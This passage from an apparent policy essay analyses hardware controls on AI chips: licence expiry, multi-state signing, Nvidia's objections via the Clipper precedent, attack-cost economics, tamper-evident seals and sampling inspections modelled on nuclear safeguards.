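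If the authority lost its keys and had no backup, every chip would stop once its allowance ran out, and nobody could restart it. A network failure would also stop any chip whose allowance ran out, but only until the connection returned. Licences valid for several days would give operators time to renew them by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier. Longer licences would be safer for honest owners, but a smuggler with a three-month licence could keep using his chips for up to three months after the authority decided to stop him.

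If several states shared control, they could also fail to agree. In the arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, each set of rules expires after perhaps three months, and every approving state must sign the next one. A single state could therefore shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature. A state that had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips would gain a large advantage from such a shutdown.

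To prevent this, a majority of the states could be allowed to extend the old rules. But if too few signatures were needed, some states could sign strict new rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. Their chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting sets of rules, but they leave the details to further research.

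## Whether the record of past failures applies to AI chips

In August 2025 Nvidia publicly opposed off-switches in AI chips, using Clipper as its main example. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes three claims about Clipper: researchers found fundamental flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software, key escrow created central weaknesses that adversaries could exploit, and the mere existence of government access made users trust their systems less. Nvidia concluded that an off-switch would also be a single point of failure, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

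### What Clipper's record supports

The attacks on Clipper do not support the first claim, because they helped owners escape wiretaps but did not let anyone tamper with somebody else's telephone. Clipper is better evidence that owners can evade a rule, a problem Nvidia's post does not mention.

The second claim is right in principle, because Clipper's escrowed keys were a central target. But a thief who stole a licensing key for AI chips could only let forbidden chips run, not see what other owners were computing or shut down their chips. Nvidia already guards a central key, which it uses to sign the H100's firmware, and the chip checks that signature.

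The third claim has the most support, because hardly anyone outside the government bought AT&T's Clipper telephone. But the phone was expensive and other encryption was available, so distrust was not the only reason it failed.

Nvidia objected to controls that could disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent", but most current proposals are not secret. CNAS argues that licences and verification need neither hidden monitoring nor back doors, and a buyer would know about the licence before paying. In its post, Nvidia rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature because phone owners choose and control that feature. This is a real difference, but a control that the owner can turn off will not stop a smuggler.

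### The sceptics' evidence

Baker and colleagues give more detailed evidence, and they do not oppose the idea. One of them, Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND, has written widely on governing AI through its computing power. The group calls the record of hardware security features "mixed at best". In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version of the TPM, despite its high security certification. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had failures in secure boot. Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for confidential computing and roots of trust.

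iPhones are the main counterexample. In the early 2010s owners often removed Apple's restrictions, which they called jailbreaking. Publicly known methods now work only on phones whose operating system is several years out of date.

Baker and colleagues doubt that AI chips will match this soon. Researchers told them that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia had no programme to reward people who report flaws, and other companies rarely offer more than $100,000, which is less than the mark-up one dealer charged on four smuggled chips. Nvidia's AI chips also lack a region used only for security, which several of the experts thought would help.

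Flaws in a chip's circuits are usually permanent. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The replacements would also have to be designed, and *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that major changes to a chip typically take two to three years.

Rohlf expects attackers to find and exploit any flaw in an AI chip's controls, because a state trying to evade export rules will spend far more than people who jailbreak phones. He also expects them to target the source code and the engineers who wrote it. He thinks the controls must be nearly perfect to have long-term value, since the adversary will have the chips and may not install fixes.

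A more hopeful reading of the record is that chip makers never tried very hard. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the forum of the blockchain organisation Flashbots, attributes the recent attacks on Intel's and AMD's memory encryption to weak demand for security. Intel dropped SGX's protection against replayed data because the protection slowed the processor. This supports the view that better protection is possible, but it also suggests that buyers of AI chips, who pay for speed, will not ask for it unless a government does. One expert told Baker and colleagues that it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security.

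### A film can be copied, but a chip cannot

Much of the pessimism about locks on devices comes from copy protection. Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, explained why they expected it to fail. All four worked at Microsoft, which was selling such systems. By "darknet" they meant all the ways people share files, from discs passed between friends to websites. They made three assumptions:

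1. Some users will be able to copy anything that a company distributes widely.
2. People will copy things if they can and want to.
3. Fast connections link them to one another.

So one skilled person can supply everybody else. A lock that stops 999,999 users out of a million still fails if the last one puts the film online. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), a blog post about the paper, called this "break once, infringe anywhere" and concluded that copy protection has to be perfect.

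This argument does not carry over directly to AI chips, because nobody can copy computing power. Unlocking one H100 yields only one more working H100. An attacker who wants 10,000 has to obtain and unlock each one, so a lock that only slows him down still reduces how many he gets. Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous buyers, and excluded military and industrial secrets.

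A method of attack could still spread as copies of a film do, if it works through software. Biddle and colleagues noted that most commercial copy protection was open to class breaks of this sort. The AI model itself could also spread this way, because its weights are a file. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or repair a model once someone has released its weights to the public.

How much leakage a control can tolerate depends on its purpose. An export rule meant to limit a country's total computing power is still mostly effective if 5 per cent of the chips escape it. A rule meant to prevent anyone from training a certain kind of model could fail if a single group of unlocked chips is large enough to train one.

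### Buyers who are easier to find

A games console uses little power and sits in a private home, whereas ten thousand of Nvidia's B200 chips give off up to 12 megawatts of heat, not counting cooling equipment. Ansari reports that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. But the images cannot show what the computers are doing, and power use alone does not distinguish AI training from weather simulation.

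AI chips also have different owners from copy-protected consumer goods. Biddle and colleagues thought goods sold to corporations were in less danger of piracy, because corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. A large cloud company is unlikely to risk prosecution and its supply of new chips to escape a licence, but smugglers who work through shell companies have less to lose.

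Only three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, made the most advanced processors in 2023. CNAS therefore argues that a few allied countries could ensure that every leading AI chip had the same controls. By contrast, the makers of copy protection had to persuade many rival manufacturers to adopt it, and the designers of Clipper had no power over encryption software. But this advantage may not last, because China is spending heavily on its own chip factories.

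Owners also depend on the chip maker for drivers and repairs, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. But buyers of smuggled chips have paid well above the manufacturer's price, presumably without a warranty, so not every buyer needs official support.

### When an attack pays

Whether an attack pays depends on V, the gain from each unlocked chip, as well as on the one-off cost F and the cost per chip m. An attacker who unlocks N chips comes out ahead when

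N × V > F + N × m, or N > F ÷ (V − m).

Suppose an unlocked chip is worth $20,000 more to the attacker than a locked one, an illustrative figure of the same order as the smuggler's mark-up of about $26,500. If a method costs $10 million to find and $2,000 a chip to apply, the attacker gains $18,000 on each chip and recovers the $10 million after unlocking 556 chips. The table shows other cases, including a much more expensive search.

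| Cost per chip (m) | Chips needed if F is $10 million | Chips needed if F is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 500 | 50,000 |
| $2,000 | 556 | 55,556 |
| $15,000 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| $20,000 or more | Never pays | Never pays |

A $10 million search costs about $15 a chip when spread over the 660,000 chips in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, and a $1 billion search costs about $1,500 a chip. Making the first break harder therefore does little to deter an attacker who has many chips. Raising the cost of each further break deters them much more, and a cost above $20,000 per break makes the attack unprofitable at any scale.

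The risk of destroying chips also raises that cost. Suppose each attempt costs $2,000, but one in five sets off a tamper response that ruins a $30,000 chip. Five attempts then cost $10,000 in work and $30,000 in hardware, and unlock four chips. The cost per unlocked chip rises from $2,000 to $10,000, and the number of chips the attacker must unlock to recover $10 million rises from 556 to 1,000.

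### Bypasses in software

A software-only bypass brings m close to zero. This makes little difference to an attacker who already had a $2,000 physical method, since the number of chips he needs falls only from 556 to 500. It matters far more for designs that rely on a high cost per chip, such as Petrie's security blocks, where a shared flaw could reduce the attacker's cost from $500,000 a chip to the cost of running a program.

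Once someone publishes a method, F is zero for everyone else, and an owner with a single chip can profit. If the method were physical and cost $15,000 a chip, though, each new user would still have to find a laboratory and pay that amount for every chip. Nintendo's Switch and Sony's PlayStation 3 were open to methods that others could reuse at little cost once published, and the Xbox One was open to a physical method that has to be repeated on each console.

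To reduce the risk of a software bypass, the part of the chip that checks licences should be small enough for engineers to examine completely. But small circuits have less room for protection against physical attacks. Ansari thinks Petrie's allowance of 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers add circuits to detect glitches and hide the power use of the signature check.

### States and AI tools

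The cost model assumes that the attacker wants to make money. A government might pay $50,000 to unlock a chip worth $20,000 on the black market if it needs the chip for a weapons programme and cannot buy another. V is higher for such a buyer, so the cost per chip has to be higher too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against state-level attackers as an unsolved engineering problem.

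AI tools reduce the work needed to find an attack method. AI models already find many flaws in ordinary software, and an AI chip's firmware is software. There is less evidence that they can find flaws in circuits. Ansari cites a program that rediscovered, without human help, flaws in the protected areas of small microcontrollers that people had found by hand. That program used logical analysis rather than machine learning, although the laser-microscope attack described earlier did use machine learning.

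If such tools cut F from $10 million to $1 million, an attacker whose method costs $2,000 a chip would need 56 chips to break even, and one whose method costs $15,000 a chip would need 200. Attacks costing $20,000 or more a chip would still not pay. AI might help the operator of an ion-beam machine find the right wire, or find a software flaw that makes the machine unnecessary, but it does not make the machine cut faster.

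Chip designers can use the same tools before manufacture, but they usually can't change the circuits afterwards. An attacker can use the tools of 2030 on a chip sold in 2027. This is a stronger reason for caution than anything in the older record, since most of the locks described so far were attacked by people working by hand.

### Chips without the rule

A buyer who can get an equally good chip without the rule has no reason to unlock a controlled one. V in the model is then zero, and the rule can fail even if nobody ever breaks the lock. Biddle and colleagues described the same problem with proposals for players that would detect hidden marks in pirated music. A player with a detector is less useful to its owner than one without, so they expected manufacturers to include detectors only if the law required it.

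Estimates of how soon China could make such substitutes differ widely. Ansari quotes one assessment that China's factories are "generations behind" in important equipment, and another that some of its chips are close to recent Western designs. CSIS reports allegations that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If they are true, controls on the few advanced factories did not stop one of them from supplying the substitutes.

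Controls may also speed up the search for alternatives. In a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues, summarised by Ansari, very strict export rules can backfire by encouraging the rival country to develop its own technology, while loose rules encourage evasion. Beijing can also push buyers towards alternatives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that China can approve American chips selectively, or allow them only to customers who also buy Chinese ones.

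### The value of a temporary lock

A technical protection can be worth having even if everyone expects it to fail. The best measurements come from Denuvo, software that protects computer games from copying. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 Denuvo-protected games sold on the online shop Steam between 2014 and 2022. Publishers lost about 20 per cent of a game's revenue if pirates broke the protection in the first week after release, but only about 5 per cent if they took six weeks.

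Volckmann did not have sales figures, so he estimated them from users' reviews and the number of people playing. To separate the effect of piracy from other differences between games, he relied on what he called the "randomness" with which Denuvo is cracked (quoted by TweakTown). The result would be less reliable if pirates tended to attack certain kinds of game first. The German technology site heise online reports that after twelve weeks it made practically no difference whether a game was still protected, and that Volckmann suggested publishers could remove the software at that point.

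AI chips also lose their value, though over years instead of weeks. Suppose a chip does $8,000 worth of work in its first year, and this halves each year to $4,000, $2,000 and then $1,000. A lock that holds for the first two years covers $12,000 of the $15,000 total, or 80 per cent, even if it then fails completely.

The comparison has limits. Denuvo protects each game separately, and a publisher can use a newer version for its next release, but an AI chip whose lock has been broken stays unlocked. The harm from misusing a chip also may not fall as its price does. An old chip can still help train a dangerous model, and better training methods let developers do more with the same hardware. The study shows that delay can be valuable, but it is not evidence that a chip's lock will last two years.

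### China's questions about the H20

Buyers may distrust a control whether or not anyone can break it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to include tracking. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

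China summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in its H20 chip about two weeks after the Trump administration had let the company resume sales of the chip to China, according to CTV News. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door that would give someone remote access or control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

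Proposals in Washington had caused trouble for a chip that, according to its maker, contained no such control. But the episode is weak evidence of what ordinary customers think. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security inquiry helps to persuade them. The government might have found another reason even if American lawmakers had never mentioned tracking.

### Lost sales and civil liberties

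CSIS expects customers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe to look for other suppliers if American chips report to Washington. It compares this with the F-35 fighter. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or withdrawn from purchases, partly because of concerns about American control through the aircraft's software and partly because of rising costs. CSIS also says that Clipper caused commercial losses for American technology companies, but gives no figures or source.

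Buyers of the most advanced AI chips currently have few alternatives, so many might accept a control they disliked. But they would still have a reason to invest in replacements. The effect on sales could therefore be small at first and grow later, which makes it hard to measure before the decision is irreversible.

Other objections concern the power these controls would give over users. Heim and two co-authors, quoted by Ansari, warned that "intrusive compute governance measures risk infringing on civil liberties". Monitoring could reveal trade secrets, and an oppressive government could misuse a register of who owns which chips. Large AI companies might influence the licensing rules to keep out smaller rivals. Countries without advanced data centres or chip factories would have little say in the controls.

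Supporters reply that the controls would cover specialised data-centre chips, not people's own computers. This is true of the main proposals, but CNAS says limited controls on consumer graphics cards might be useful if export rules also covered the cards. Petrie and colleagues note that various parties, from the chip's owner to a group of states, could control the rules. An owner who sets his own rules gives up no power, but he cannot use them to convince a government that he is restraining himself unless he lets it check.

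CNAS (2024) argues that without export controls, governments might instead need "an intrusive surveillance regime" to stop adversaries from misusing advanced AI. A chip that proves one fact, such as the amount of computation in a training run, could reveal less than an official would learn from reading the company's records. This is a good argument for verification but a weaker one for an off-switch, which gives the authority power over the owner as well as information.

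Clipper used a secret cipher, but the FlexHEG proposal recommends building the guarantee processor from published designs that anyone can inspect. Outsiders could then find flaws earlier and confirm that the design had no hidden functions, though someone would still have to check that the factory had followed it.

### Seals and inspections

Nobody can guarantee that a state could never open a chip, so Ansari would accept one that shows tampering to an inspector. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites with inspections, cameras and records of material, and has no remote switch for turning off a reactor. CNAS considers tamper-evident chips a promising next step where inspectors can visit occasionally, and Baker and colleagues suggest examining a random sample of sealed enclosures.

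The sample can be fairly small. If an owner has tampered with a fraction f of his chips, the chance that s random inspections include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ˢ.

Inspectors need to examine 299 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of catching an owner who has opened 1 per cent of his chips, whether he has 100,000 or a million. If a skilled repair hides the damage half the time, they need to examine 598. If he has opened only one chip in a thousand, they need to examine 2,995, even if they notice all the damage. The method therefore suits rules about large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips running for months.

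An inspector also has to know which chips exist and where they are supposed to be. Otherwise, an owner could show the inspector only intact chips and keep the altered ones elsewhere. CNAS wants a system for tracking chip ownership for this reason. The owner also must not know in advance when the inspection will happen or which chips will be sampled, as Rehman notes is the case in nuclear inspections.

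The seal has to cover every component an attacker might use, because even a perfect seal on the processor would not reveal an interposer in the memory slot beside it. A software bypass would leave no physical mark, so inspectors would also need a reliable way to check the firmware. The inspected company needs protection too, because an inspector could steal its secrets or sabotage its machines. Baker and colleagues would borrow another practice from nuclear arms control and have the company's representatives accompany the inspectors throughout the visit.

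Inspection depends above all on someone letting the inspectors in and acting on what they find. Two states that had signed an agreement might accept visits, and so might a company in an allied country that wanted to buy more chips. The Institute for Security and Technology says that in China even the licence conditions on legally exported H200s are hard to audit once the chips have arrived. A smuggled chip has no declared address to visit, so preventing its use still depends mostly on how hard it is to unlock.
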